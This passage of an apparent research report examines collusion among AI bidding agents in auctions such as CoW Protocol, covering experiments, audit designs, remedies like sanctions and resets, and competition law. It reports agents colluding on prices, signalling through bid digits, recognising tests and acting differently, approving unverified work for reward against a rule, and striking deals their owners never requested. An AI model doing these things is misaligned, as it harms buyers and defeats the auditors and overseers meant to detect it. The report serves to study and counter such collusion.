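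To see whether agents would collude without instructions, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private message channel and otherwise left their instructions unchanged. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of 19 models, but the judge's score rose by at least one point out of five with only two. The increase with 11 models is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show some increase, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose with 15 models, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

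A coalition's success also depended on which agents were in it. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually succeeded, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed.

These measures require the auditor to know which agents belong to the coalition and what a good result would look like. Both are hard to establish for solvers, which are meant to compete rather than pursue a shared goal. Reading the agents' stated reasoning can't replace testing their behaviour. *Faithful yet Collusive* found that stated reasoning did not reliably reveal collusion in pricing experiments across nine models.

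### Who could test a private solver?

All these researchers controlled the agents they tested, but real solvers belong to private firms, whose bidding software is their main business asset. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Harrington proposed in 2018 that authorities examine the code of pricing algorithms and test them in realistic conditions. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) instead argues that rules should rely only on observable data, to protect intellectual property.

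*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) suggests a compromise in which an authority would get a frozen version of the pricing agent and could test what it would charge in any situation, without seeing its code or training data. If each agent looks only at the previous period's prices, the authority can map every possible situation to the one that follows. Most situations tend to lead straight back to the usual price in a competitive market, while many pass through a period of low prices first in a collusive one.

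They tested this on 1,800 pairs of Q-learners. Three features of the maps had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with collusive profits. The method doesn't require estimates of the seller's costs, which are a weak point of regret audits. But it can miss agents that respond to cheating with permanently low prices. It would also be impractical for a language model that remembers 30 periods and writes notes to itself, because there would be too many situations to map.

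CoW already has part of what a forced-deviation test needs. CoW Protocol's *Integrating your solver* describes a "shadow competition", which receives live orders but only simulates the trades. CoW Protocol says outsiders can also run the auction software themselves on live orders. But the solvers' own software stays on their owners' machines, so an outsider could not recreate the bidders.

The shadow competition also differs from the real one in that nobody earns or loses money, and some participants may be prototypes. An agent that has learned from months of live auctions might take part without what it learned. Each request goes to an address that includes the name of the environment, according to CoW Protocol, so a solver can easily tell a test from a real auction. Its owner could program it to bid honestly only in tests.

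A language-model agent might recognise a test and change its behaviour without any such instruction. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, recognised the vending-machine benchmark it was in. Nakamura and colleagues tried to make their tests realistic but didn't measure whether the models recognised them as tests.

An auditor could partly guard against this by replaying real auctions. The solver's owner would hand over a frozen copy of the agent with its notes and history. The auditor would run it on a past day's orders and compare its bids with CoW's public record. If they didn't match, the owner might have supplied a better-behaved version, though some mismatches would be innocent, especially if the agent used a model on someone else's servers. The auditor could then change one rival's bid and see how the agent responded. However, a dishonest owner could supply a copy that reproduced the recorded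 bids but behaved differently once anything changed.

If CoW couldn't get copies, it could test the live market. It might pay a solver to bid more aggressively on randomly chosen orders, which should help the users who placed them. The auditor would then compare how rivals bid after these orders with how they bid after similar orders without the extra competition. If a rival's bids had a standard deviation of $2, detecting an average change of 50 cents with 80 per cent power would take about 250 orders in each group, assuming the orders were independent. CoW handles thousands of trades a day, so this is feasible for common tokens. But rivals might treat the paid solver as an outsider, in which case their response wouldn't show how they treat a ring member that cheats.

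## Measures that make collusion harder to sustain

An audit may show that solvers are colluding without giving the venue a way to stop them. To stop them, the venue has to change who bids, what the bidders remember and see, or what they lose by colluding. Researchers have tried several such measures on AI agents, but almost never in an auction.

### More bidders

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) put two to five language-model agents in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. All the agents ran on the same 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They saw one another's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. Each setup had ten games of up to 1,000 rounds.

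The study reports price rises of 22 per cent with two patient agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. All four figures use $1.47 as the competitive price, which is correct only for two sellers. Competition pushes the price lower as sellers join, so the reported figures understate the later rises. The study's demand formula gives the right benchmarks:

| Sellers | Agents' price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise as reported | Rise above own competitive price |
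|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Adding a third seller made buyers worse off. The three agents charged $2.00, the price a monopolist owning all three firms would have charged, although they could also have settled on it because it is a round number. With five sellers, prices never converged. The lowest final price in each game averaged $1.51, so the other sellers' final prices averaged at least that much.

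The five agents had enough reason to collude, since their instructions set δ at 0.95 and the formula for a ring of five requires only 0.8. They seem to have failed because they couldn't agree on a price. Their failure is more encouraging than the theory, which implies that the number of solvers hardly matters when auctions are seconds apart. But 1,000 rounds would take only about two and a half hours at CoW's pace, and five agents might agree on a price if they had a week.

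One more strong solver might therefore not be enough for a concentrated venue like UniswapX. Attracting several is expensive. In the model by Chitra and colleagues, the number of solvers that enter grows only with the square root of the number that could enter, and large bonds keep out small firms.

### More varied bidders

Keppo and colleagues also paired agents that differed from each other. They repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5 mini, a more capable model, running five games per setup.

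| Pair | Price rise, DeepSeek-R1 | Price rise, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | 22% | 57% |
| One cares only about current profit | 10% | 36% |
| One can't see the other's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| One is a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% | not tested |
| One is a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% | not tested |
| One runs on a smaller model | 21% | not tested |

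Differences in patience and data between agents more than halved the price rise with DeepSeek-R1. The Q-learners disrupted collusion even more, because they kept changing their prices and didn't respond to the other agent's attempts to keep prices stable. A difference in model size barely weakened collusion. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it.

The GPT-5 mini results are less reassuring. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, and lost many customers as a result. By the study's demand formula, two sellers earn only about 7 per cent more at that price than competing sellers would. When one agent pursued only current profit, the average price fell to $2.00. Buyers paid less, but the agents' pricing became more profitable, since two sellers both charging $2.00 would earn about 50 per cent more than competing sellers.

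A venue could deliberately add variety, for instance by funding a solver that ignores the threat of a price war and bids hard for every order. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites a study in which a single participant playing a no-regret strategy, which would pass a regret audit, could break algorithmic collusion. The funded solver would need to be good at finding routes, because solver A can ignore a rival that can't beat C.

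### When rivals rent the same model

Firms that rent AI agents have few suppliers to choose from. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* by the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition regulator. If four solvers rent their agents from these three companies, at least two share a supplier.

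Sharing a model seems to matter little for collusion. In Xu and colleagues' bidding experiment, the bids of agents built on the same model were only slightly correlated. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated two-firm markets with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. On its scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), pairs built on one model averaged 3.0 and mixed pairs 3.2. The Q-learner results suggest that a venue would gain more from solvers with a different kind of algorithm than from solvers with different language models.

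Sharing an agent already trained to bid is riskier than sharing a general-purpose model. Tran and Yu found that an agent trained to respond to a rival's price cuts often kept prices high when it competed against a copy of itself. When solvers share a supplier, one update can also change how several of them bid on the same day. That could spread collusion, but it would also let the supplier fix the problem for all of them at once.

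### Resetting or replacing agents

Cahyono tested what happens to collusion after it has formed, using a code-review task rather than a market. Two agents check each other's code, and a rule lets them approve it only after reading the complete log of the other's work. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and a message holds only 200, so an agent that obeys the rule must always reject. But each correct verdict on the work earns 10 points, so approving usually earns more points than rejecting. Once two agents had twice approved each other's work, Cahyono saved their history and resumed copies of it under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then broke the rule.

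| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, and agents were told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |
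| Reward stopped, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stopped, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward had little effect on two of the three models. Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped ended the joint violations, because the newcomer always followed the rule. But the agent that stayed kept approving unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts. If the reward continued, collusion formed again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer ran on a different model. By contrast, the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied mostly stopped colluding when they met a new partner.

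Wiping all memory eliminated collusion only when the reward had stopped too. With the reward still running, all 15 pairs of fresh DeepSeek agents were colluding again within five rounds. Solvers in a ring keep earning money from it, so a reset would probably only delay collusion. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents took 195 rounds to converge on a high price, which is about half an hour at the pace of CoW's auctions. Convergence might take much longer in real auctions because they are noisier, but frequent resets would also erase what an agent had learned about finding good routes.

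A venue can't wipe an agent's memory, because the agent is private software. Even if the owner agreed to a wipe, the agent could recover much of the lost information about its partner from the public record of past auctions.

These results may not apply to markets. Accepting a summary is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can obey, and it doesn't obviously hurt anyone. Cahyono also ran two market simulations, but fresh agents didn't compete in them, so there was no honest behaviour to return to.

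The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause of the collusion. When Cahyono lifted the message limit so that agents could read the full logs, colluding agents rejected deliberately faulty work in 133 of 135 cases. In an auction, agents collude because holding back is profitable, and that profit is much harder to remove.

### Giving a ring less information

A ring needs to know whether its members are cheating. Suppose two equally able solvers share the profit from each order and would earn nothing if they competed. If a solver notices its partner's cheating with probability ρ in each auction, the formula that Keppo and colleagues derive reduces to

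δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + ρ).

With ρ = 1, this gives the familiar 0.5. With ρ = 0.01, δ must be at least 0.99. At CoW's pace, with a 1 per cent chance each day that the ring ends for some other reason, δ is about 0.999999, so the ring survives even if members notice only one act of cheating in a million. Making bids harder to observe therefore won't break a patient ring unless it makes cheating almost undetectable.

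The winner and the price are on the ledger, so a venue can't hide them, but it has more control over the other information a ring uses.

| Information | How a ring uses it | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and price | To see who cheated | Users checking their trades |
| Rivals' bids during the auction | To top a cheat's bid at once | Nobody, in a sealed auction |
| Losing bids afterwards | To learn how hard outsiders bid, and whether a member bid as agreed | Auditors, and solvers checking their rewards |
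| Private messages | To make the deal | Nobody |

Disclosing losing bids can help a ring, but regret audits and tests of paired bidders depend on those bids. In the first-price ring, A bids $4.60 because it expects C to bid $4.50. If A had never seen C's bids, it would have to guess, and would probably bid higher to be safe, which would pay the seller more.

Publishing losing bids after a delay would help auditors more than rings, since a statistical test on months of data loses little if the last week is missing. A delay much longer than a week would cause problems, because CoW pays solvers weekly and a solver needs its rivals' bids to check its reward. Complaints about prices below the public pools must also arrive within three months of the trade. But a short delay wouldn't hurt a ring much, because a solver's bids last week are a good guide to its bids today. A venue could withhold losing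 bids for longer if it gave an independent auditor immediate access.

Keppo and colleagues provide the closest evidence on hiding information. When one agent couldn't see the other's past prices, prices rose by 7 per cent instead of 22 with DeepSeek-R1, but still rose by 42 per cent, instead of 57, with GPT-5 mini. The experiments did not test hiding both agents' prices or delaying them.

Closing private channels between solvers has almost no downside, since a solver doesn't need to read its competitors' messages. In the double auctions that Agrawal and colleagues simulated, sellers were less likely to collude when they couldn't message each other. Agents could still signal through their bids, for instance by agreeing on a meaning for the last few digits. A venue could make this harder by rounding bids to the nearest few cents, at a small cost to users.

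### Published sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules stop collusion. In their simulation, two firms decide in each round how much to make of two products, and they can collude by each taking one product for itself. The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Games with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
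| Instructions forbid collusion | 3.02 | 44% |
| Published sanctions, enforced automatically | 1.82 | 6% |

In the third condition, a conventional program monitored the public market data for signs of collusion, such as firms moving together or each specialising in one product. Firms received a warning for the first offence. Later offences brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to normal behaviour. The program had to follow a published document that set out these rules, and every firm received a notice of its status each round.

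The instructions alone had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 mini colluded more with them than without. But when Keppo and colleagues told agents running the same model to avoid collusion, prices usually fell to around $1.04, barely above the cost of $1. The results may differ because an agent setting a price can easily see how to avoid collusion, while an agent choosing quantities of two products may not recognise that it is dividing the market. Owners have little reason to give their agents such an instruction, since no firm would willingly sell at cost.

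Besides deterring violations, the sanctions changed agents' behavior after violations, which were frequent. Over the 90 games, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in all but nine games. A venue copying this scheme would have to be willing to fine its solvers regularly.

The experiment's collusion score measures specialisation and market concentration, which the program also punished. Agents could lower their score by making a little of both products without selling more in total. The firms' profits fell by 16 per cent, but part of that fall may be due to the fines. The results therefore don't establish how much buyers gained.

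A similar program would do harm in solver auctions. In an honest market, solver A wins every order because it has the best route, and a fine for high concentration would punish it for that. Sanctions would have to be based on better evidence of collusion, such as B repeatedly bidding $4.90 when it could deliver $8, and they would have to be large. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same deterrence condition as in section 5. If A and B gain $3 on each order and the venue has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching them each time, the total sanction must be at least $3,000 per order.

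### Paying the runner-up

Rewards can also make collusion less attractive. Since 30 June 2026, CoW Protocol has given the same total weight to each completed market order that a solver must fill in full when it divides its weekly reward pool for serious bids. A bid therefore earns more on an order that few other solvers bid on.

In the order on which A offers $10, B $8 and C $5, C's share of the weight rises from 22 to 33 per cent if B stays out. A newcomer offering $7 would then get 32 per cent. A ring therefore makes the order more rewarding for outsiders, which should help attract them.

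B's own incentive is weaker. Bidding just under $5 instead of its full $8 costs it only about 30 cents from the pool, while the ring gains $3. To offset that gain, the pool for this order would have to be about $30 instead of $3, which is more than the whole $10 fee.

Multiplying a solver's payment by its settlement rate also makes collusion harder, because a solver that wins nothing all week has a rate of zero, so a ring member can't get paid for losing bids alone. But the rule also denies payment to an honest runner-up that never wins, even if it keeps A's bids high.

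The pool may do more to expose rings than to deter them. CoW funds it with what remains of the solvers' share of fees after paying the winners. When B holds back, A's reward rises from $2 to $5, and this order's contribution to the pool falls from $3 to nothing. Every honest solver then loses a little, so each has a reason to look for the ring and report it. No study has tested whether the payments reduce collusion.

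### Why competition law looks for an agreement

An agreement between solvers to hold back can break the law even if no venue rule forbids it. In August 2026, an American jury convicted a supplier of erosion control products, one of its executives and an employee of rigging bids on public road contracts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), they and their competitors divided the contracts by region, then bid too high on purpose or declined to bid. B does much the same when it stays out so that A can win. The individuals face up to ten years in prison, and the company faces a fine of up to $100 million.

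Tacit collusion is much harder to prosecute, because the main American law against cartels, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. A firm that keeps its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war is acting alone, and a law against that would have to regulate how firms set prices. Competitors may also charge similar prices because their costs are similar. Plaintiffs in federal court have therefore needed evidence that tends to exclude independent action, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

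A shared pricing service can supply that evidence. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a case against Atlantic City hotels that used the same pricing platform. According to Morrison Foerster, an agreement was plausible because the hotels gave the platform current private data on prices and occupancy, each understood that its competitors were doing the same, and they followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. The court decided only that the case could proceed, and a criminal prosecution would need proof beyond reasonable doubt.

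None of those facts has to be present when two solvers run separate agents that learn from the public ledger to hold back from competing. Calvano and colleagues found this kind of collusion, which would be hard to challenge under current American law.

### What the new statutes cover

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal when it is part of an agreement to restrain trade or when someone coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price.

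If two solvers rented a bidding service that reads CoW's published bids, the service would probably meet this definition. According to the legislative analysis described in Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the law covers public as well as private data, but not a firm's own pricing software. Renting the service still wouldn't be illegal without an agreement or coercion. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, but legislators dropped that ban, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). The reform did make it easier to sue, because a complaint in California now has to show only that an agreement is plausible.

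New York goes further but covers only rental housing. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B* prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. The statute treats this as an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords made a deal. Whoever operates or licenses the software can also be liable. A similar law for auctions would cover a shared bidding service, but not two separate agents. It would also need different wording, because New York's definition requires that the software recommend prices, while an agent-solver sets its own.

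The European Union can also use its ban on abuse of a dominant position against collusion. Several firms can hold such a position together, even if they coordinate only tacitly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (September 2026) set out how it will apply the ban to conduct that excludes competitors. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach*, the guidelines note that authorities have rarely used the ban against tacit coordination but may still need to, for instance where firms use algorithms. The guidelines would apply more clearly to a group of solvers that used a price war to drive out a newcomer than to a group that only paid users too little.

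### Who answers for an agent?

The California and New York laws apply to persons and companies, so an AI agent can't be the defendant. The obvious defendant is the firm that uses the agent, and both laws can also apply to the supplier of a shared pricing tool.

The law is less clear when an agent makes a deal that its owner never asked for, as agents did in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. If two firms' agents agree on prices by email, a court might treat that as an agreement between the firms, but neither statute addresses this directly. New York's standard of reckless disregard would help here, because an owner that deployed a model known to form cartels, let it message competitors and never checked its messages would find it hard to claim ignorance.

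American prosecutors already expect firms to check the tools they use. Morrison Foerster quotes Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, telling companies to "know what data go in, where the outputs go" and whether the tool pools competitors' private information. Glad also urged firms to report possible violations before finishing their own investigation, because the department's leniency programme favours the first to come forward. This adds a new way to cheat on the ring between solvers A and B, since if B's owner finds the deal in its agent's messages, it can report A and seek leniency for itself.
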